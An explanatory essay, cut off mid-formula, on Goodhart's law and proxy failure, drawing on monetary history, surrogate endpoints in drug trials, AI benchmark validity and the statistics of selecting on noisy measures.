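# Goodhart's law in technical programmes: how a measure replaces its purpose, and how to guard against it

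## What Goodhart's law says and how a measure replaces a purpose

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number becomes less trustworthy once people start using it to guide decisions. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985 and mentioned the idea in a 1975 conference paper on monetary policy. Most people know it in the wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the usual example, teachers whose jobs depend on test scores drill pupils for the test, so scores rise but knowledge does not. Central bankers, hospital managers, research funders and people who train AI systems have all encountered versions of it. Several fields gave it their own names, so related ideas are called Campbell's law, goal displacement and the cobra effect.

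### The terms, in one example

Suppose a firm of heating engineers has a contract to keep an office building warm. The goal, G, is what the programme is for, which here is the air temperature at the desks. Nobody wants a thermometer over every desk, so the engineers put one sensor on the wall of each room. Its reading is the measure, M, a quantity that somebody observes and records. It is also a proxy, because it stands in for a temperature that nobody records. The difference between the two is the discrepancy, so M = G + discrepancy. If the sensor shows 20.5 degrees while the desks are at 20, the discrepancy is half a degree. As long as it stays near half a degree in every room, the sensor is a good guide to the temperature at the desks.

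Now the landlord offers a bonus for every room whose sensor reads 21 at nine in the morning. The reading has become a target, a measure that someone asks, pays or trains others to improve. The bonus also puts the reading under pressure, which grows with the size of the bonus and the number of methods the engineers have time to try. They can insulate the roof, which raises both M and G, or hang heavy curtains beside the desks, which raises G but barely changes M. They can also move the sensor to the wall above the radiator, which takes ten minutes and raises only M. The sensor may then read 21 while the desks are at 17, increasing the discrepancy from half a degree to four without anyone falsifying a reading. This is proxy failure, in which improving the proxy no longer helps the goal.

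### What Goodhart saw in the money figures

In 1970 Goodhart and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, estimated how much money people and firms in Britain would hold at given levels of income, prices and interest rates. Goodhart recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the relationship looked quite stable for both narrow money (M1) and broad money (M3), which also includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank of England preferred M3, largely because its staff could trace changes in it to particular kinds of credit. A stable relationship meant the Bank could manage the amount of money through interest rates alone, and it used the result as one argument for removing the ceilings on bank lending that had been in force, more or less continuously, since 1939. The ceilings ended in September 1971, along with the cartel through which the big banks had fixed their interest rates.

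The relationship broke down within a couple of years. Broad money had grown by 72 per cent by December 1973, according to the historian Duncan Needham (2014). In the Bank's own post-mortem, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Graham Hacche compared forecasts from equations fitted to the years 1963 to 1971 with the results for the next ten quarters. The M3 forecast was too low in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them it missed by more than twice the equation's standard error, the usual size of its mistakes. The M1 forecast missed by that much in only two quarters. Hacche attributed the breakdown mainly to the reform itself. The big banks were now bidding against one another for large deposits for the first time, which made it more attractive to hold money in the forms that M3 counts. Goodhart adds that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing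 it straight back.

Other countries had similar trouble in those years. Goodhart was intrigued that the worst breakdown almost always affected whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned that observation into a joking footnote for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

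The footnote is weak support for a general law. In a later note titled *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart called it a "throwaway line" based on "some limited empirical observation", and listed other things that could have upset the figures, including the oil shock and a boom and bust in property. He also mentioned that countries tended to choose the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record until then. The chosen aggregate was therefore likely to become less steady even without any pressure on it, because the best record out of several usually owes something to luck. Britain also had no published target for M3 in 1975. Denis Healey, the finance minister, announced one in July 1976, according to the chapter *The 1981 Budget*.

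The founding case does not quite fit the way people now tell it, because no one was gaming a target. The Bank trusted a regularity enough to change the rules, but the regularity had depended on the old rules. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives an everyday example. Sales of wedding rings in April probably predict weddings in June, and births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings. The correlation was real, but it depended on a custom that people could drop. Robert Lucas, an American economist, made a closely related argument in 1976. Steele finds it less gloomy than Goodhart's, because Lucas thought forecasts could survive a change of policy if the model included how people would react to the change.

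### How the wording changed

*‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997) is about the auditing of British universities, not monetary policy. Strathern credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had generalised Goodhart's remark in a book chapter on accountability the year before. Goodhart's "regularity" was a relation between the money stock and the incomes it was supposed to predict. Strathern's version refers only to a "measure" and omits the cautious "tend to". People can apply it to any measure, which must be a large part of its success.

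It is also false as worded. The blog essay *Goodhart as epistemologist* gives the counterexample of a thermostat, which both measures and targets the temperature of a room without making temperature a bad measure. The essay concludes that the law concerns proxies for the internal states of complex systems, states that nobody can observe directly. That seems right, but as the office building shows, a thermostat is safe only while the air at the sensor is the air people care about and nobody has a reason to move the sensor. A second essay on that blog, *Trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, notes that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the start of modern inflation targeting, so he probably did not think that every target defeats itself.

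### Three events under one slogan

Even with the wording repaired, the slogan covers three events that can happen separately.

The measure can lose its information. British policy later gave a clearer example of this than the one Goodhart started from. The Thatcher government, which took office in 1979, made a target for M3 the centrepiece of its financial strategy. When the last direct control on deposits was removed in June 1980, Bank staff expected M3 to rise by a little over 2 per cent in the month, but it rose by nearly 5. M3 continued to grow fast into the early 1980s, and the government missed its target. Yet Goodhart writes that inflation, which the target was meant to reduce, fell at about the rate the government wanted, under high interest rates, a strong pound and a short, sharp recession. M3 had stopped being much of a guide to incomes and prices.

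Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, added that using a measure can also make the goal itself worse. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Versions of the law go back to 1969, so Campbell probably has priority over Goodhart. In Campbell's example, school achievement tests may be good indicators under ordinary teaching, but when scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and distort the teaching as well. In the office building, if the sensor above the radiator also controls the boiler, it will switch the heat off early and leave the desks colder than they were before anyone offered a bonus.

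The old lending ceilings had a fault of this kind, which Goodhart describes in *Competition and Credit Control* (2014). The ceilings applied to loans customers had drawn, but many customers had agreed overdrafts they could draw on whenever they liked. If they expected tighter controls, they drew early, before the bank could withdraw the offer. The harder the authorities pressed the banks, the more reason customers had to increase the lending the ceilings were meant to limit.

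People can also forget the goal. In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton called this "goal displacement". Officials follow a rule because it serves some purpose, and in time they come to follow it for its own sake. This can happen without a number or any cheating, and everyone involved may be sincere. The landlord does it when he answers each complaint about the cold by producing the sensor log. In the other two cases somebody can still catch the problem by comparing M with G, but here the people who ought to make the comparison no longer see a reason to. This is called target substitution when a whole programme counts the measure as its success, and surrogation when one person habitually thinks of a measure as the thing it stands for.

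### Why technical programmes are exposed

When a problem has a number attached, a team can solve it, show a committee the number before and after, and ask for money to do it again. The team can't do this with a goal like "make the building comfortable", and especially not with "advance the science". Demands for accountability increase the advantage of measurable problems. *The Costs of Accountability* (The American Interest, 2015) argues that anyone who objects to counting, benchmarks and rewards for measurable performance seems to be defending secrecy and imprecision. It also grants that decisions based on standardised measurement are often better than judgment from personal experience, so throwing out the numbers is no remedy.

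Steering directly by the goal is rarely possible either. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons. Many goals are too costly or too abstract to observe. Nobody can foresee every consequence of every action, so a measure that works now will fail to account for some action that becomes possible later. Anyone who must choose consistently among many options needs to rank them, which encourages the use of a single scale.

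Convenience also affects which proxy people choose. In a commentary on that paper, Higgins, Gillett and Ross (2024) draw on psychology to argue that making a proxy easier to read can make it less faithful. M3 may be a small example. The Bank preferred it largely because staff could break it down and analyse it, but M1, the aggregate it passed over, was the one that held up after 1971.

Goodhart observes in *Goodhart's law* that authorities often want to show that they have met their targets, and may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation to claim success. Appearances also mattered from the start with the M3 target. Bank officials, including Goodhart, warned the new government that the link between M3 and incomes was not reliable enough for ministers to rely on it as heavily as they did. Ministers published exact figures with no caveats because they wanted the policy to look firm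 and credible.

### One mechanism behind many cases

John and colleagues think all these cases, and others from brain science and ecology, share one mechanism. A regulator, meaning anything that rewards or selects agents, has a goal but uses an imperfect proxy to decide which agents to reward or select. There is pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal when the agents' rewards or survival depend on the proxy and the system is complicated enough that some actions improve the proxy without advancing the goal. The heating engineers' three options match the three kinds of cause in the paper's diagram: causes of both, causes of the goal alone, and causes of the proxy alone. Effort drifts towards the last kind because those actions often take the fewest resources.

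A measure can replace its purpose without anyone intending it. Peahens choose mates by the males' tails, and on one theory the tails grew until the harm to survival outweighed the gain in mating. At least one published reply disputes that runaway sexual selection counts as a failure. Many addictive drugs act on dopamine, which the brain uses as a rough signal of value, so drug-taking registers as valuable regardless of its effect on the person.

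The paper opens with a case that did involve intent. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid rat catchers for each dead rat. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid a cent for each tail instead and opened the offer to the public. Thousands of tails came in. Residents also began to see live rats without tails, which the catchers had perhaps spared to breed, and some people set up rat farms. When the city ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

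There is much weaker evidence for the better-known version of this story, in which a colonial government in India pays for dead cobras and people start breeding them. John and colleagues cite only a 2001 book by the economist Horst Siebert, published more than fifty years after British rule ended. They cite a historian's study for the Hanoi rats, which makes the rats the better example to use.

John and colleagues say that proxy failure is often only partial. Some proxies stay informative even as they inflate. If every school marks more generously, for example, grades may still rank pupils roughly correctly. Other proxies are hard to fake because they depend directly on the goal. Pressure on the regulator also helps. Oliver Braganza, one of the four co-authors, explained in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that a firm whose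 indicators lead it to make unusable products will not survive in the market, and that its managers know this. He qualified the point by adding that profit is itself only a proxy for welfare.

It is still unclear how much this single mechanism explains. The authors expect proxy and goal to diverge more readily in more complex systems, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this. Their evidence is mostly a long table of cases in which a proxy failed. The table supports the claim that the pattern occurs in very different settings, but it doesn't show how often a proxy under pressure still works well enough.

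## Stating the purpose and choosing what to measure

The people who set a programme's measure have the most freedom before anyone has recorded a reading or earned a bonus. At that stage, it is worth writing down the purpose without naming any measure, listing what the candidate measure leaves out, drawing the causal route between the measure and the goal, and then asking what would raise the measure without helping the goal.

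A workable statement of purpose names something the programme can affect, in words that would let people say the measure had gone wrong. People tend to put target numbers in the statement. If a landlord says the heating contract is there to get every sensor to 21 degrees, he has described a target, and by that statement the heating cannot have failed while the sensors read 21. "The air at the desks should be warm" is better, because the desks can be cold while the sensor reads 21. Warm air is still a proxy for what people want, which is to work without feeling cold, and someone beside a large window in January may feel cold in air at 20 degrees. A statement can also be too broad. "Keep the tenants happy" is probably true of the contract as well, but heating engineers control very little of what makes tenants happy.

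The wall sensor doesn't measure the cold window or the draughts, and the landlord's bonus counts only the reading at nine in the morning. Heat passes from the boiler through the radiators to the air, and from the air to the people. The sensor reading is not a step in that chain, so moving the sensor earned the engineers their bonus without warming anyone. If the landlord paid for hot radiators instead, the engineers would at least have to heat something that heats the room, although they could still leave the windows open.

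### Three kinds of proxy

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), the philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes three ways a proxy can differ from a goal. Each needs a different check.

A subset proxy responds to only some of the features that make up the goal. Neth gives the example of a university department that measures research success by counting publications. The papers' significance and originality are "unmentioned features" because the count ignores them. Since time is limited, the department eventually publishes many variations of the same paper, and the count rises while the research gets worse. Neth also works out conditions under which optimising such a proxy must eventually do harm. A list of omissions helps most with this kind of proxy. The entries to worry about are those that compete with the measured features for the same time or money.

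A proxy can also include every feature that matters but weight them wrongly. If the goal is αx + βy and nobody knows α and β, people may just add x and y. Suppose a software team considers a crash four times as bad as a slow page but deducts one point for each. A change that fixes three slow pages and introduces one crash raises the score by two points, even though the team would consider it a net loss (3 − 4 = −1). The team won't find this fault by listing what the score omits, because it omits nothing. It has to ask which trades would raise the score and whether it would accept them.

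A correlated proxy may contain no part of the goal. People care about x but record y because they believe the two go together, as ring sales and weddings did in Steele's example. Whether y is a good proxy for x then depends on why they go together, and the causal sketch is needed to work that out.

Many measures stand in for their purpose in several ways at once. An exam tests only part of a syllabus, and its marks may not reflect what matters in that syllabus. Employers then use the result to predict how well someone will do a job that the exam did not test.

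### Surrogate endpoints and the arrhythmia trial

Medicine has unusually good evidence on correlated proxies, because a randomised trial can record the proxy and the goal in the same patients. Researchers make trials shorter and smaller by using a surrogate endpoint, which is a laboratory value or physical sign that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a trial of finasteride, a drug tested for preventing prostate cancer. The trial might have needed more than 50,000 men to measure the effect on symptoms or deaths. Counting cancers found by biopsy cut the number to about a third. But roughly 30 per cent of men over 50 have prostate cancer without symptoms, while only 9 per cent develop clinical disease and fewer than 3 per cent develop fatal disease. A drug could therefore reduce positive biopsies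 without preventing any illness or death.

The classic failure is the use of drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. People with irregular beats arising in the lower chambers of the heart have almost four times the usual risk of cardiac death, so doctors expected suppressing those beats after a heart attack to save lives. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them well, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved all three for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had tested whether they reduced deaths.

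The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial made that check. Twenty-seven centres began randomising patients in June 1987, according to the trial record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The investigators first gave patients the drugs openly, to find those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Only these patients entered the double-blind stage, where they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo. This design favoured the surrogate, because the drugs had already improved the measure in everyone being compared.

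The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), their later report on the two drugs, gives the deaths among 1,498 patients over an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
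| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

That is 8.3 per cent of the patients on the drugs and 3.5 per cent of those on placebo. The investigators continued testing moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped it too because of excess deaths. Fainting, heart failure, angina and further heart attacks were no more common on encainide or flecainide than on placebo, so a doctor watching for non-fatal problems would have had no warning. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

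The drugs affected the heartbeat as their makers said, the doctors who prescribed them had a respectable theory, and nobody had gamed the measure. But the doctors lacked evidence that *changing* the measure would change the goal, which is a much stronger claim than that the two are correlated.

### Where the causal route can fail

Fleming and DeMets describe four causal routes by which a surrogate can mislead. In one, the surrogate plays no part in causing the outcome. Fleming gave an example in a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Pregnant women with HIV are less likely to infect their babies if they have a high count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, but raising the count with interleukin-2 late in pregnancy had no effect on transmission.

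A surrogate can also overstate a treatment's benefit when the disease does harm by several routes and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. It can also miss a real benefit. Researchers testing gamma-interferon in children with a rare immune disorder considered using the killing of bacteria as their endpoint, but instead ran a longer trial that counted serious infections. The drug cut infections by 70 per cent but had no effect on the bacterial measure, so they would have rejected a good treatment if they had relied on the surrogate.

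Fleming and DeMets worry most about treatments that have unintended effects on the outcome, independently of the measure. They cite a pooled analysis of 50 trials of early cholesterol-lowering treatments, which reduced cholesterol by 10 per cent on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 per cent, roughly as expected, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, and overall mortality rose by 1 per cent.

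A sketch made in advance is worth making because people can test in a trial any arrow they had to guess at. It would not have settled any of these cases, though. Fleming and DeMets admit that even afterwards they can only speculate about what went wrong, because nobody fully understands the diseases or the drugs.

### Prentice's criteria

In the same month that the trial stopped its first two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, published a strict standard for using the word "surrogate". Testing whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid way to test whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. To make this workable, write λ(t) for the death rate at time t, M for a patient's surrogate readings up to then, and x for the treatment. Prentice asks for two things:

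- The readings must carry information about the death rate: λ(t | M) ≠ λ(t).
- For anyone who already knows the readings, learning which treatment the patient had must add nothing: λ(t | M, x) = λ(t | M).

(A further condition rules out the odd case in which a treatment changes the surrogate in ways that exactly cancel in their effect on average risk.)

Correlation is enough to meet the first requirement, but the heart drugs failed the second. Prentice's criteria require two patients with equally few extra heartbeats to face the same risk of death, even if one of them has so few only because of flecainide. If frequent extra beats quadruple the risk of cardiac death, and the drugs suppressed them in every treated patient, cardiac deaths should have fallen to roughly a quarter of the placebo rate, but in the trial they were 2.8 times the placebo rate.

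The x in the formula means that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Prentice thought that some summary of blood pressure readings might serve for comparing blood pressure drugs but was unlikely to serve for cholesterol drugs. Smoking histories could stand in for lung cancer in a comparison of educational programmes but would be useless for comparing pills meant to prevent the disease. The part of the theory that technical programmes most need is the habit of validating a measure together with the method of improving it, as cholesterol drugs show. Later and stronger drugs, the statins, cut both cholesterol and deaths, and the surrogate began to look sound. But when a trial added a new drug, torcetrapib, to a statin, blood fats improved again while deaths, heart attacks and strokes increased.

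Prentice's criteria are awkward to check because doing so takes data on both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the surrogate was meant to avoid the long wait for that outcome. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) also note that the criteria are not straightforward to verify and match Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are binary (yes-or-no events).

Correlations between patients can be a badly misleading guide to choosing a surrogate. In a trial Fleming described, kidney patients received either a standard or a high dose of a drug that raises the share of red cells in the blood. Within each group, a share ten points higher went with a 30 per cent lower risk of death. The high dose raised the share by nearly ten points, so on that basis deaths should have fallen by at least a quarter, but they rose by 30 per cent. Statisticians therefore prefer to compare whole trials and ask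 whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved survival most. According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a 2026 paper on prostate cancer, Germany's health technology institute regards a surrogate as highly reliable if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for this correlation across trials lies at or above 0.85, and as invalid if the whole interval lies at or below 0.70.

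Some surrogates do predict the outcome they stand in for, though Fleming remarked that they "tend to work best where you need them the least". Across 18 trials of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, treatments that delayed or reduced recurrence improved survival in proportion. But recurrence comes so soon before death in that disease that measuring it instead of survival saves little time.

### What regulators accept

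American law now recognises two grades of surrogate, listed in the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. A surrogate "known to predict clinical benefit" can support ordinary approval. One that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval, after which the company has to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. Blood pressure is in the higher grade for drugs against hypertension, whatever their mechanism, and reduction of amyloid plaques is in the lower grade for antibody drugs against Alzheimer's disease. The table has over 200 entries, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*.

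The table's rules loosely follow Prentice. The FDA decides case by case whether to accept a surrogate, depending on the disease, the patients and how the drug works, and it removes a surrogate from the accelerated list if the expected benefit does not appear in confirmatory trials. For example, a company can use bone density to get an osteoporosis drug approved for men, but only after the drug has been shown to reduce spinal fractures in postmenopausal women.

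Reliance on surrogates has nevertheless grown. According to AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?*, surrogates supported 48 per cent of drug approvals in 1995–1997 and 60 per cent in 2015–2017, and 94 per cent of cancer drug approvals in 2020. In a review cited by the 2026 prostate cancer paper, only 14 per cent of cancer drugs approved on surrogates later showed longer survival. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* reports that common surrogates often correlate weakly with survival and that follow-up trials are commonly delayed. Many of the confirmatory trials also rely on surrogates, as AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports, so they check one proxy against another.

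The 14 per cent figure means that for most of these drugs nobody has demonstrated a gain in survival, which is presumably the benefit patients care about most. The other 86 per cent did not necessarily fail, because a trial can miss a real gain if it is too short, or if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse.

The FDA has begun to respond with a draft guidance, *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), which recommends that every randomised cancer trial be designed to assess survival, if only to detect harm. It mentions several drug programmes in which early results did not match survival, including drugs that acted against tumours but whose toxicity outweighed the benefit. The draft is not binding, and companies may still use a faster primary endpoint where survival takes too long to measure. In October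 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said the agency would also compare surrogates with clinical outcomes in past accelerated approvals, according to BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh’s biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025).

### Construct validity, when nobody can count the goal

A cancer researcher who doubts a surrogate measure can eventually check it against the number of deaths. Psychologists who test personality and engineers who test whether a computer program can reason have no comparable outcome to count. They have to argue that the test measures the quality it is named for, and the strength of that argument is called construct validity.

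Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well people make that argument for language models, the AI systems that produce text. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark (a fixed, shared test for comparing models). Then 29 specialists recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers claimed.

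About 22 per cent of the papers did not define the quality under test. Of those that did, 47.8 per cent used a contested definition, as often happens with words like "harmlessness", so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4 per cent) offered any evidence that the test was valid, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or error estimates to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

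These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. But the general picture would hold even if the counts had fairly large errors.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Those on recycled datasets and on test questions that leak into a model's training data are mostly about AI, where makers can also game a benchmark in other ways. The rest apply to almost any technical test:

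- Define the quality, say what the definition excludes, and measure its parts separately if it has parts.
- Remove or measure other skills that affect the score. A model may know an answer and lose the mark because it got the required format wrong.
- Sample test items from the whole range of the task. Questions from an exam that bans calculators have numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so they reveal little about harder sums.
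- Report the uncertainty in every score, and say whether the test is large enough to separate the things it compares.
- Study the failures. If they come from something other than the quality under test, change the test.
- Explain in writing why this task and this scoring method stand for that quality.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and judge the set a generally valid test of school mathematics. People go wrong when they treat a high score as evidence of "logical reasoning" in general, because the problems cover only part of it. Calling a test valid therefore makes little sense without naming the claim its score is meant to support.

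A further check is to compare scores from several tests. Two tests of the same quality should rank products in much the same order, and tests of different qualities should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety quality often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same ability, and in some cases a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. One widely reported score for social bias, BBQ-accuracy, agreed more closely with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, so a company that publishes only that score may be reporting how well its model reasons.

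Weak agreement between two benchmarks is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't show which one is at fault. Desai and colleagues point out that one may be bad, or their makers may have meant different and equally sensible things by the same word. The second possibility is another reason to write down the purpose.

### Questions for a proposed measure

- Does the statement of purpose make sense to someone who has never heard of the measure, and could that person use it to say the measure had failed?
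- Which parts of the goal could get worse without changing the measure, and do they compete with the measured parts for time or money?
- If the measure adds several things together, which trades between them would raise it, and would the people the programme serves accept those trades?
- Does the measured quantity help to cause the goal, or do the two merely share a cause?
- What is the cheapest way to raise the measure without helping the goal?
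- Has anyone recorded both the measure and the goal under this method of improvement, or only under an older one?
- Do other tests of the same quality, in a different format, give a similar ranking?
- Who will go on recording the goal itself, at least in a sample of cases, after the measure comes into use?

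## Estimating how far a measure can be pushed

A measure can pass all those questions and still fail when people push it hard enough. For example, a test rig that reliably separates good pumps from bad ones may be a poor way to find the best pump in ten thousand. A team can partly estimate how far a measure can be pushed with simple arithmetic before it sets a target, but the limit also depends on conditions that nobody can observe until people are working to meet that target.

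### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from ordinary measurement error. In the model, M is G plus a normally distributed random error. Suppose a manufacturer builds 100 prototype pumps, measures the efficiency of each on a test rig and puts the one with the highest reading into production. That pump is probably better than average, but the rig probably also overstated its efficiency, so it will probably be less efficient in service than it was on the rig. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four failures because it affects every inexact measure.

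Extremal failure happens when pressure takes a system beyond the range in which people observed it. In the simplest model, the discrepancy has one value for readings up to some threshold and a different value above it. For example, wind instruments may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so an engineer who learned from ordinary gales how much damage to expect at each reading would underestimate the damage in a hurricane. The change can also be gradual, as when a straight line fits a slightly curved relationship well over the tested range but poorly far beyond it.

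In causal failure, improving a measure breaks its link with the goal. A company planning a wind farm may have a perfectly accurate map of wind speeds, but if it builds enough windmills, they will slow the wind and the map will no longer apply. In the model, someone sets the measure M directly, or sets a variable that lies between the goal G and M, and M then carries no information about G. The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths are another example.

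Adversarial failure needs a second party with its own goal. In one model, that party's goal changes from G′ to G′ + M when someone offers a reward for M. The party then looks for a cause of M that was constant in all the earlier records, and changes it. For the heating engineers, that cause was the position of the sensor. The failure can also happen without a reward, as when a supplier who knows how a buyer tests batteries sends the batches on which the test reads high.

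Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failure, but causal and adversarial failure require someone to act on the system. This difference matters when estimating because old records of M and G contain evidence about measurement error but very little about actions nobody had yet taken.

### The arithmetic of picking a winner

A team can calculate the effect of regressional error in advance. Suppose G and the discrepancy are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. Let k be the number that makes G − kM uncorrelated with M. The covariance of G and M is just Var(G), because the discrepancy is independent of G, and the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(discrepancy). So

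k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(discrepancy)).

With normal variables like these, uncorrelated quantities are also independent. Learning that M = m therefore leaves the average of G − kM at zero, which gives

E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(discrepancy)).

In words, the team should multiply any reading by the share of the variation in M that comes from real differences between candidates.

For the 100 pumps, take the standard deviation of true efficiency as the unit and count from the average pump. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, which leads to these figures:

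| Standard deviation of the rig's error | Correlation of M and G | Winner's reading | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

Of the winning pumps, the one selected on the noisiest rig has the highest reading but the worst actual performance. A manager who compared the rigs by their best readings would mistakenly choose the noisiest rig.

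The winner's true value is the correlation times 2.51, so the team can raise it by reducing the error or by testing more pumps. Testing more pumps is an expensive way to do this. With an error of 1, the highest scorer among 10,000 prototypes has a true value of about 2.7, only slightly more than the 2.51 that a perfect rig would find among the original 100.

It is debatable whether this counts as Goodhart's law. The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that it doesn't, using the example of height and basketball. The best player may be 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random 7-foot person would probably be worse, but taller people are still better on average. Height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse at the top of the range. The post would reserve the name for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation already implies. Manheim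 replied in the comments, mainly by pointing to later work that he said conceded or addressed the post's points.

The pump figures support the objection. In this model a higher reading always means a better pump on average, and testing more prototypes never does harm, so it seems right to regard regressional error as ordinary noise. A programme still has to allow for it, because a pump that delivers half of what its test indicated will look like cheating unless somebody calculated the expected shortfall beforehand.

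### Thin and heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. If they are more common, pushing the measure can have a quite different result. Suppose half of all candidates are good (G = 1), half are bad (G = 0), and one of them has a reading of 10. Either it is good and the error was 9, or it is bad and the error was 10. The odds depend on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9. They work out as follows for three kinds of error:

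| Reading | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Exponential error (mean 1) | Power-law error (frequency falls as the fourth power of size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 to 1 that it is good | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 13,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 290 million to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

With normal errors, a higher reading is stronger evidence that a candidate is good. With exponential errors, a reading of 20 is no stronger evidence than a reading of 5. With power-law errors, which statisticians call heavy-tailed, a reading of 20 is weaker evidence than a reading of 5, and a really extreme reading is almost no evidence either way. Heavy-tailed errors may be present wherever a rare fault, such as a slipped decimal point or a short circuit, can produce an enormous reading.

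*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves more general results for errors that are independent of the goal. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors are exponential, pushing M beyond a certain point neither helps nor harms. With power-law errors, the average goal among the selected candidates first rises and then falls back to where it would be with no selection at all. If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, M becomes an excellent guide to the very best candidates.

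They also offer a rule of thumb. If ρ is the ordinary correlation between M and G, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. By this rule, the narrowest safe selection is about the top half of candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent at 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule is meant for thick-tailed errors, and even there it can be far too cautious. In one of their examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, harm begins at a selection rate of about one candidate in four million, but the rule sets the limit at one in 256. For normal errors with a correlation of 0.99, their formula allows selection down to roughly one in 50 billion before M and G become nearly uncorrelated among the selected candidates. Correlation is the figure people most often report about a proxy,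 but it is of very little use for estimating how far the proxy can be pushed.

All this assumes that the errors are equally large for good and bad candidates. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied what happens when they are not. In their setting, an AI system produces n answers to a problem and a scoring program picks one. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers are both normally distributed, with right answers higher on average but wrong answers more spread out. Picking the best of n then helps at first and later does harm, because the very highest scores come from the more variable group. The two groups' best scores draw level at about

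n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2(σ₂ − σ₁)²],

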